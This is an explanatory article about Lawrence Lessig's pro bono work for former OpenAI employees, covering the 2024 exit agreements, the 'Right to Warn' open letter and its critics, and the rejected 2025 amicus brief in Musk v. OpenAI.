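# Lawrence Lessig's pro bono work for OpenAI whistleblowers and the right of AI employees to warn the public

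## OpenAI's exit agreements and how Lessig came to represent its former employees

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, has represented former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pro bono since the spring of 2024. The work began with a narrow dispute over the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It grew into a public argument that people who build AI systems need a "right to warn", which would let them report serious risks without punishment from the company, even when no law has been broken.

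*Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, describes Lessig as the Roy L. Furman Professor of Law and Leadership. He founded Creative Commons, an organisation that promotes public access to copyrighted work. He had previously represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents about the harm the platform did to society, according to Gazetteer SF, which interviewed him in June 2024.

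OpenAI began in 2015 with a nonprofit mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is smarter than humans in every area, benefits everyone. In 2024 a nonprofit board still controlled the for-profit business in which employees held stakes. Several people who left that year had stopped believing the company would put the mission ahead of its products.

Whistleblower protection laws partly determine what such a person can safely say. They forbid employers to retaliate against people who report wrongdoing, for example by dismissing them, suing them or taking away their equity. California's whistleblower statute was the most important such law for staff at the leading AI companies. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that it covered only reports of law-breaking, so it did not protect an engineer who thought a legal product was dangerous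 and said so.

### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which are shares in the company's future profits. Employees earn these units over time, and the units they have already earned are their vested equity. For many people at OpenAI, this equity was worth more than everything else they owned.

Departing employees received a separation letter. Anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to documents obtained by the news site Vox and quoted by the blogger Hasnain. Gizmodo, also drawing on the leaked papers, reported that some people had only a week. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully and from public information. Admitting that the agreement existed was also a violation. Anyone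 who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to a Vox passage reproduced by the software developer Willison.

Companies often offer departing staff additional money, as severance pay, in exchange for silence. OpenAI instead asked them to stay silent to keep what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take it away "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider repeated.

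Suppose a researcher leaves because the safety testing looked rushed. No law required the testing, so the researcher has no violation to report and no whistleblower statute to rely on. Publicly calling the company careless would breach the agreement and put the researcher's equity at risk, even if it revealed no internal secrets. The researcher cannot explain the silence either, so outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is content or barred from criticizing the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this secrecy kept most people, including many current staff, from knowing about the restriction.

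OpenAI probably could not have enforced all this. IT Brew (2024) reported that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for workplace rights, had sharply limited non-disparagement terms in severance agreements in 2023, though its decision did not cover supervisors. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, later got legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. In her account, which the newsletter writer Zvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, she also wrote that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, though wanting a reputation for keeping to the things she had signed probably had some effect.

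### Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly forecasting how AI would develop, and resigned in April 2024. By his own account, the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign the exit agreement. Gazetteer SF put the equity at about $1.7 million, and other accounts put it at nearly $2 million. He estimated that it was roughly 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers. After talking it over with his wife, he told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his refusal, and he left.

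He was giving up most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, though he wrote on LessWrong in May, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet".

That comment, posted on 11 May, spread quickly. On 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published her report on the exit agreements. Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post on the affair, reproduces this part of the message.

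The claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is consistent with Kokotajlo's story, because he resigned in April and his 60 days had not run out when Altman posted. But a threat like this works even if no one carries it out, provided people sign.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. Within days Vox published more documents, including papers dated 10 April 2023, signed by Altman, that set out the company's powers over employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier, yet Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Executives do sign things they have not read closely, so the signatures do not prove that either man knew about the provision. In 2025 Lessig filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, with a declaration from Todor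 Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for a competitor, Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov's declaration accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement.

### What OpenAI changed

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees from the agreements. In a statement that Quartz published, OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". At the end of July it told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current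 and former employees, according to a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024).

OpenAI's emails released some former employees outright but told others only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker. Barnes noticed that her original contract allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed, so she could not tell what legal force an email had. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, was released from the promise not to criticise the company but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he had to write back and ask permission to say that he had been released. This may partly explain why so few people confirmed their release in public. AIWI counts five, against an estimate of more than 500 who may have signed. Piper, who had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before and after, was still confident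 that OpenAI had widely retracted the agreements.

OpenAI backed down under pressure from the press. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, and say that the law offered little protection. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise did not change the legal position. Any other AI company could ask its staff to accept the same terms.

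### Lessig's clients

After the Vox story, Lessig offered Kokotajlo his services pro bono, and Kokotajlo accepted. Other former employees were contacting Kokotajlo at the time. He recounted on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that he told those who felt as he did, "here's a good lawyer".

By Gazetteer SF's count, Lessig had ten clients when he wrote an opinion piece for CNN in early June and fifteen about a week later. Zvi's summary of the CNN piece refers to Kokotajlo "and ten other" employees, which would make eleven. In the piece, Lessig urged OpenAI and other companies to adopt the principles of the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In that letter, published on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

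Lessig's clients and the letter's signatories were not exactly the same people. AIWI describes him as representing the group behind the letter, but Frazier and colleagues, whose page lists Lessig as a co-author, say that he represented "some of those employees", which is the safer description. Of the thirteen signatories, seven were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there and signed anonymously, and two came from Google DeepMind. If all fifteen clients had left OpenAI, as Gazetteer SF reported, at least eight of them had not signed. Even if some clients still worked there, at least four had not signed, because only eleven signatories were from OpenAI.

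### Are vested units wages?

Lessig's main legal argument was that California law treats vested options as wages. He told Gazetteer SF that an employer cannot take back wages when someone leaves, unless the employee agrees to new terms that allow it. The employer therefore cannot demand a new promise of silence in exchange for the options. "I get to walk away with the wages I got", he said. If this is right, the exit agreement offered a departing employee nothing, and Kokotajlo could refuse it without losing his vested options.

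The principle about wages is sound. California's Labor Code requires employers to pay all earned wages when a job ends and forbids agreements that avoid this duty. The California Supreme Court applied those rules to equity in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), where a stockbroker had taken part of his pay in restricted stock and forfeited it by resigning before it vested. The court allowed the forfeiture because, under the plan's terms, he was owed no earned wages. The ruling implies that employees have a much stronger claim to stock that has vested.

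Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him just before his first equity was due to vest, then offered him a stake worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit documents. He refused too. But the wages argument does not help him, because he had not yet earned that equity and OpenAI was therefore offering him something new in return for his signature.

A bigger problem with Lessig's statement is the word "options", which, taken literally, put it at odds with a recent ruling. On 8 April 2024, two months before his interview, a California appeal court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages under the Labor Code, as CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024) explained to employers. Skillz, a mobile gaming company, had dismissed an employee named Shah for allegedly taking a confidential report and refused to let him exercise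 his vested options. A jury awarded him about $11.6 million. The appeal court set the award at $6.7 million and ruled out punitive damages because options are not wages, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer (2024).

The position is still tenable despite that. Shah won millions for breach of contract, and the California Court of Appeal's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024) let him count the rise in the share price after his dismissal. OpenAI's profit participation units also differed from options. An option is a right to buy stock at a fixed price, whereas a profit participation unit is a direct claim on profits, which looks closer to the restricted stock in *Schachter*. Neither case settles how a court would class such a unit. A contract claim against OpenAI would be weaker than Shah's, though, because he could point to a plan that promised him his options, while OpenAI's equity documents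 included the power to cancel. A former employee would first have to show that this power was void, which is what the wages argument was supposed to establish.

Even a complete win on wages would have protected only the money. Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and refusing the exit papers did not lift it. On *Hard Fork* he said it was "tricky" to give details of what was going wrong inside the company. Barnes thought confidentiality generally restrained people more than non-disparagement did, since most serious criticism draws on things a person saw at work, and a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, worried that staff who disclosed a danger could still be fired and sued for damages.

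Lessig's clients remained nervous, even though he thought they were free to talk and Altman had promised to leave their equity alone. Lessig would not say how much risk Kokotajlo was running, only that "this has been the concern everybody has had". Bullock and Arnold describe how the threat of a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement can keep people quiet even when the suit would probably fail. A former employee would still need enough money to defend the case.

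### Litigation, legislation and a separate complaint

Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was looking at "every legal option", including a suit against OpenAI and new legislation, but hoped the company would make both unnecessary by giving his clients the freedom they wanted. His clients do not appear to have sued over the exit agreements. AIWI's case study, which follows the affair into 2026, lists no such suit, and the 2025 brief was filed in a case that Musk had brought. As a result, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's units were wages or whether the exit agreements were lawful.

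Other lawyers brought a formal legal challenge in July 2024, when OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Stephen Kohn filed their letter, according to his firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say*. The complaint, based on federal securities law, alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. These lawyers had firmer legal ground than Lessig because a federal rule already protected communication with the SEC, but their complaint was narrower and didn't help people who wanted to warn the public about a lawful danger. The SEC has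 not disclosed whether it took any action.

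## The June 2024 letter: what it asked for and the dispute over it

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox exposed the exit agreements. Besides an end to those agreements, the signatories wanted AI companies to let staff report concerns about risk to regulators and, if all else failed, to the public, even if that meant disclosing confidential information.

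Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Five of them had left OpenAI: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The remaining six, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter without signing it.

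Some press accounts misreported who signed the letter. Gazetteer SF wrongly reported that Hinton had signed and that all the OpenAI signatories were former employees. Roose (2024), in the New York Times, counted nine current and former OpenAI employees in the group, but the letter lists eleven. The error about former employees matters most, because four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI and could lose their jobs. Kokotajlo told Roose that these four stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

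Nanda, by contrast, said in a statement that Zvi reprinted that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, his previous employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build artificial general intelligence had to earn the public's trust, and because he did not want the appeal to single out OpenAI.

### The argument

The signatories' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction.
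2. The companies know things about these risks that outsiders don't, such as what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work.
3. They have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also have only weak duties to share what they know with governments, and none to share it with civil society.
4. No government oversees them effectively, so current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
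5. Employees cannot do this safely, because confidentiality agreements restrict them, whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, and some of them fear retaliation.

Conclusion: AI companies should commit to four principles that would free their employees to speak.

The risks in the first step were the least controversial part at the time, since the AI companies had acknowledged them too. On the third step, the signatories said they did not trust "bespoke structures of corporate governance" to restrain the companies. OpenAI's nonprofit board is the obvious example. It fired Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, but within days he had returned and most of its members had left.

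One reason to ask companies for promises, even if they won't volunteer information, is that outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. They can't see whether a safety test was thorough, but they can often find out whether a company has sued a critic. The signatories also wanted more than promises. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders describes the principles as a direction for both laws and company policies, with details still to work out. Roose reported that Kokotajlo's group also called on lawmakers to regulate the industry.

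### The gap in whistleblower law

The fifth step depends on a legal claim that mostly holds up. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, describes a hypothetical company whose internal tests show that its AI model, once tricked past its safeguards, gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government in confidence. California's statute would protect that employee only if the release broke some law or regulation, and in 2024 it might well not have.

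Federal law offered little more. It had no general statute protecting private-sector whistleblowers, only separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railroads, food safety and workplace hazards. Some of these laws protected workers who reported dangers that broke no law. Bullock and Arnold note that railroad workers could report hazardous conditions, and that federal employees were protected when they reported a "substantial and specific" danger. Protection for reporting lawful dangers was therefore well established, but Congress had never extended it to AI companies.

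An AI employee could try to report a safety concern under a law written for something else. Frances Haugen did this at Facebook when she told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company misled investors. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that a potential whistleblower does not want to "go out on a limb and take a guess" about whether a problem is financial enough to count. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) quotes her testimony.

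Trade secret law made the problem worse. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret, but only if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not cover the employee in the bioweapon example.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who later filed the SEC complaint, thought AI workers had more protection than the letter implied. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports his view that about 45 states, including California, recognise "public policy exceptions". He argued that these exceptions allowed an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact" to go to the authorities even if the company had broken no law.

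LawAI agrees that judges have created such protections but warns that even a lawyer will often struggle to predict whether they apply. At a minimum, they stop an employer from firing someone, which doesn't help a person who has already left and fears a lawsuit. Kohn was also talking about reports to the authorities, not to the press. By November he sounded less confident, telling Bloomberg Tax that existing law would miss the vast majority of issues with developing technology and that courts would hesitate to act where Congress had not. The signatories were therefore right that there was a gap in the law, but its limits were less clear than they suggested.

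### The four principles

Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, explains the principles by the kind of information each covers. He defines confidential information as anything non-public about the company. Trade secrets are a smaller category within it, limited to technical knowledge that a competitor could use to copy the company's systems. For example, an internal argument about safety is confidential but not a trade secret.

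| What the company would promise | Who may hear the concern | What the employee may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Anyone | Public facts and personal opinions |
| 2. An anonymous reporting channel | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Any confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Anyone, including the public | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets |
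| 4. No retaliation for going public as a last resort | The public | Any confidential information related to the concern, but no more than necessary |

The letter asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements as far as they cover criticism about risk. (Saunders quotes a slightly different wording that covers all criticism of the company.) It also asked them not to punish critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit", which goes further than a promise not to cancel equity. OpenAI staff could sell their units only with the company's permission, usually in sales that it organised. In at least two of those sales, according to CNBC reporting that Zvi quotes, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. The company could therefore let critics keep their units but never let them sell. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not ruled this out.

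The letter asks for a "verifiably anonymous" process for reporting concerns, and Saunders wants each report to reach people inside and outside the company at the same time. In his example, a concern goes to every board member, a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if relevant, and a technical expert at a government body. As an example of a bad process, he describes a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep things quiet. The outside organisation would have to keep what it learned confidential, but it could still tell the public that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue.

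A culture of open criticism would let employees speak publicly about things they had seen at work, provided they protected trade secrets. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly say in meetings that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Repeating this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but a broad confidentiality agreement would forbid it. The freedom covers only concerns about risk, not complaints about an unpleasant manager.

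Saunders illustrates going public as a last resort with the example of Eve, who works at the fictional AICorp. She reports a concern through the company's anonymous channel, and its policy gives the company 30 days to say how it will respond. After 30 days without a reply, she talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. Under the principle, AICorp should not punish her. The principle would not protect her if she had ignored the channel and posted a rant on Twitter that included the company's intellectual property.

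Public disclosure comes last because nobody can undo it. A regulator can examine a trade secret without passing it to competitors, but competitors can read anything a newspaper publishes. Saunders thinks nobody should ever need this option if the other channels are fair and responsive. The option of going public gives companies a reason to build good channels, since employees may go to the press if a company ignores their internal reports.

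Eve's case is easy because AICorp never answered. If it had replied on day 29 that it had looked into the matter and disagreed with her, Eve would in practice have made the first judgement about whether the process had "failed". The signatories don't define failure, and Saunders wants companies to tolerate employees who claim that a process has failed. The letter also says that until an adequate process exists, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". Probably no AI company had a channel that met the signatories' standard in June 2024, so under the letter's terms employees could go public immediately.

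### Lessig's case for a right to warn

Lessig argued for the principles in his CNN piece, in press interviews and on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues. According to Zvi's summary, the CNN piece started from the same gap in the law. Lessig told Roose that AI was so important that the people building it had to be able to discuss its risks freely. "Employees are an important line of safety defense," he said, and if they can't speak without retribution, "that channel's going to be shut down".

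AIWI reports that he compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools. The comparison is apt because an alarm is only useful if the person who sees the smoke can pull it without asking permission. It works less well for mistakes, since a false alarm at a school leads to a brief evacuation, while a confidential document can't be made confidential again after it is published.

Lessig wanted employees to have a right to warn rather than depend on a company's promise to behave well. In June he still hoped for a voluntary solution, but he was already unhappy about the effect a voluntary gesture could have. In the CNN piece, according to Zvi, he argued that Altman's apology and the return of Kokotajlo's equity had drawn attention away from the company's "legal blunder". Zvi disagreed, and thought the story had faded as stories normally do. By November Lessig was calling it naïve to think AI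 companies could police themselves. He told Bloomberg Tax that the companies would not deal with the risks themselves, and said, "We need regulation."

People can accept this argument even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, but a sceptic who put it at 1% could still agree that safety testers will notice problems before anyone else and should be able to report them.

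The principles Lessig endorsed limit what employees could disclose publicly and when. Employees would protect trade secrets when they criticised a company openly, and would try a confidential channel first if an adequate one existed.

### "Avenues for employees to express their concerns"

OpenAI responded that staff could already speak up. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held told Roose that they had "avenues" for doing so, including an anonymous hotline. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the company also pointed to its new Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and OpenAI's own safety leaders.

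Both of these were inside the company, which was what the signatories had complained about. In a statement that Zvi reprinted, Hilton described OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, as thorough and well drafted. But he said that if managers gave the team too little time to carry it out, the team could turn only to OpenAI, and the public would never know. Ziegler told CNN, in remarks quoted by AIWI, that outsiders find it very hard to tell how seriously the company takes its safety commitments.

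Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience, if he describes it accurately, is a more direct reason to doubt the internal route. He says he sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak security, got an official warning from human resources for it, and was later told that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner was describing his own dismissal, but Zvi, writing more than a week after he gave this account, had seen no denial.

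OpenAI moved closer to the letter's requests later that year. In November, a spokesperson told Bloomberg Tax that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees who raised issues with any government agency. But the company still treated revealing trade secrets as a breach of confidentiality.

### Where were the revelations?

Other critics were disappointed by how little the signatories disclosed. The journalist Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to actual products and decisions. He found only one specific allegation in the New York Times coverage, and Microsoft denied it.

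Roose reported Kokotajlo's claim that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India, using an early GPT-4, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft's spokesman first said the tests had used no OpenAI models. After the article came out, he confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later. The incident shows why insiders matter, but it doesn't prove a culture of recklessness on its own. Without Kokotajlo, the public would probably never have heard of the test, and Microsoft's first answer about it was wrong.

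Kokotajlo said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of artificial general intelligence, according to Gazetteer SF. His remark made Newton's objection harder to answer, because it raised the question of why confidential information was worth fighting over. The best answer is that anyone can argue from public evidence about whether very capable AI would be dangerous, but only insiders know whether a particular company skipped a particular safety review, and the letter was mostly about that. Newton ended up agreeing that employees should be able to talk openly about what they were seeing.

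Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected details of bias, misinformation and loss of control, but instead found people worrying about a piece of paper they had signed. He agreed that legal protection was necessary but wanted the signatories to take a stand first and accept the consequences. "But what have they got to lose? Everything? Sure," he wrote. He reasoned that they were smart people and could write books.

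Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. But relying on such sacrifices is a poor general policy for finding out about danger, because the person who sees the problem must also be unusually brave or rich. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, told the Senate in September that for anyone considering whistleblowing "it's you and you alone" against a company with a lot of money and lawyers. Hammond's complaint also doesn't fit someone like Nanda, who had nothing to reveal and wanted the protection in place before anybody needed it.

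### Trust inside the companies

The most serious criticism came from Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and supported whistleblower protections in some form. He objected to the principle on going public with confidential information. In posts that Zvi reprinted, he called the letter a serious error that would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He argued that information from a leading AI company can be dangerous in the wrong hands, however good the motives of the person who releases it.

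He also worried about the working relationship between safety researchers and their colleagues. He said AI company staff had long been free to talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe, on the understanding that they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that understanding, he feared, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would know less about the risks they were supposed to catch.

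Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her experience was different. Colleagues there asked for her views on launches, knowing she might delay or stop them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is a good answer to the idea that nobody wants an objector involved in decisions, but it doesn't address leaking, since Askell was describing objections she made inside the company.

LawAI supports new whistleblower laws but shares part of Achiam's concern. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could get a competitor's secrets just by hiring the right employee, and a public warning about a dangerous capability might help someone reproduce it.

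Achiam exaggerated the letter's demands. "Carte blanche" is hard to reconcile with terms under which employees would use a confidential channel first and avoid releasing information unnecessarily. His criticism is stronger for the period before such channels existed, when each employee would have decided alone what to disclose. But his alternative, a right to discuss risk without revealing any confidential material, would have added little to what he said staff could already do. It would not have covered the Bing test, or an employee who sees a bioweapon result and wants to tell the government.

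Zvi took a middle position. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but the last went too far, because no company's promise to forgive a leak would be believable and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. In a real emergency, he wrote, people should break the rules and take the consequences. But he wanted to limit those consequences, and he treated being fired, losing equity and being sued as separate matters. At a minimum, he thought, companies should not sue or blacklist someone for sounding the alarm. That limit seems reasonable, because a company may have good reason to stop trusting an employee who went to the press but does not need to bankrupt them.

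## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI and what became of it

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, with Lessig as their lawyer, asked a federal judge to hear their argument that the company's nonprofit should stay in control of its business. Four of them had signed the June 2024 letter by name, which expressed distrust in corporate structures as a way to restrain AI companies. The two positions are compatible, since a person can think a nonprofit board is a weak check on a company and still object to removing it.

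### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's plan

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court in August. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given money for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had used it to build a business that made them rich. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that he claimed more than $44 million. Altman and OpenAI denied promising that the organisation would always remain a nonprofit. They said Musk had wanted control for himself and was now attacking a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

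In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to the nonprofit, as Murray and Andhov explain in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026). In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and support charitable projects but no longer control it.

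OpenAI argued that it had to restructure because it could not raise the funds it needed while the nonprofit had control, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*. The company also said the nonprofit would benefit, because its shares would become more valuable as the company grew and would pay for more charitable work. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round.

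Musk asked the court to block the conversion until his case came to trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, so OpenAI could proceed.

### What the twelve former employees argued

Lessig filed the proposed amicus brief on 11 April 2025 for twelve former OpenAI employees. Four of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had signed the 2024 letter. The others were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, most of them in AI safety and alignment research or policy.

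The former employees first argued that OpenAI's executives had repeatedly told staff that nonprofit control was essential to the mission, and that the company had used it to recruit people who worried about AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep OpenAI honest. Altman also testified to the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Lessig wrote in the brief, quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on such commitments.

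The former employees also made a more specific argument about safety, based on the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Under the clause, OpenAI is supposed to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if the rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This would be bad for OpenAI's shareholders, who would be giving up the race when the technology was nearly within reach. The former employees argued that a company controlled by shareholders could not credibly promise to do this, because its owners would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". They concluded that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up its controlling role.

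This is a good argument about incentives, but it assumes that the nonprofit could have made OpenAI stop. The board's failure to remove Altman in 2023 suggests otherwise, since Murray and Andhov attribute his return to pressure from Microsoft and the staff. Asking thousands of people to help a competitor win would probably provoke at least as much resistance. Still, a board with legal control can try to stop the company, which a minority shareholder can't do.

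In his three-page declaration, Markov went beyond his accusation about the exit agreements and concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who was probably lying about other important things, including the company's commitment to its charter. He called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without slowing OpenAI down.

Markov worked for a competitor, which is one reason to discount his declaration. But he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity". That makes the declaration hard to dismiss as self-interested, though his inference could still be wrong. Even if Altman lied about the exit agreements, OpenAI could have been sincere when it wrote the charter and drifted away from it later.

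Reuters and others described the filing as support for Musk. Markov rejected that description on X, writing that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest".

OpenAI did not respond directly to what Markov had said about Altman. It told the group in a short statement that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. The company added that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, and xAI were public benefit corporations too. But the twelve had objected to the nonprofit losing control and hadn't claimed it would disappear. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI doesn't answer that objection, because neither had started as a charity. OpenAI's fundraising argument was a better reply. If the company could not raise enough money under nonprofit control, the nonprofit might have ended up controlling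 a lab that had fallen too far behind to influence anything.

### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers denied leave to file the brief, so she never weighed its arguments. She explained why in a footnote to her 1 May 2025 ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss parts of Musk's case. She wrote that the proposed brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she had to resolve for those motions.

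In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that even if everything in the complaint is true, it doesn't add up to a valid legal claim. The judge therefore assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy. Firsthand confirmation of those allegations from twelve former employees can't help the judge decide that question.

The judge had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group that also opposed the restructuring. Encode filed while she was considering Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have blocked the conversion until trial. A judge deciding on an injunction looks at evidence and considers, among other things, whether the order would serve the public interest. Encode's brief addressed that question directly, arguing that it was in the public interest for a nonprofit to keep control of such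 powerful technology. By the time Lessig filed, she had already refused the injunction.

The refusal was mostly ordinary procedure. Courts also have a broader reason to be wary of such briefs, because an amicus brief full of recollections about meetings and promises would bring facts into the case without an oath or cross-examination. Markov's declaration was closer to testimony, but OpenAI still had no chance to question him about it.

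The former employees' brief made a public-interest argument much like Encode's, with more facts behind it. Encode's brief was not purely legal either, since it cited opinion polls. If the former employees had filed in time for the injunction, the judge might well have accepted their brief. Timing therefore probably explains her refusal better than any difference in quality, and the refusal is not evidence of whether the former employees were right.

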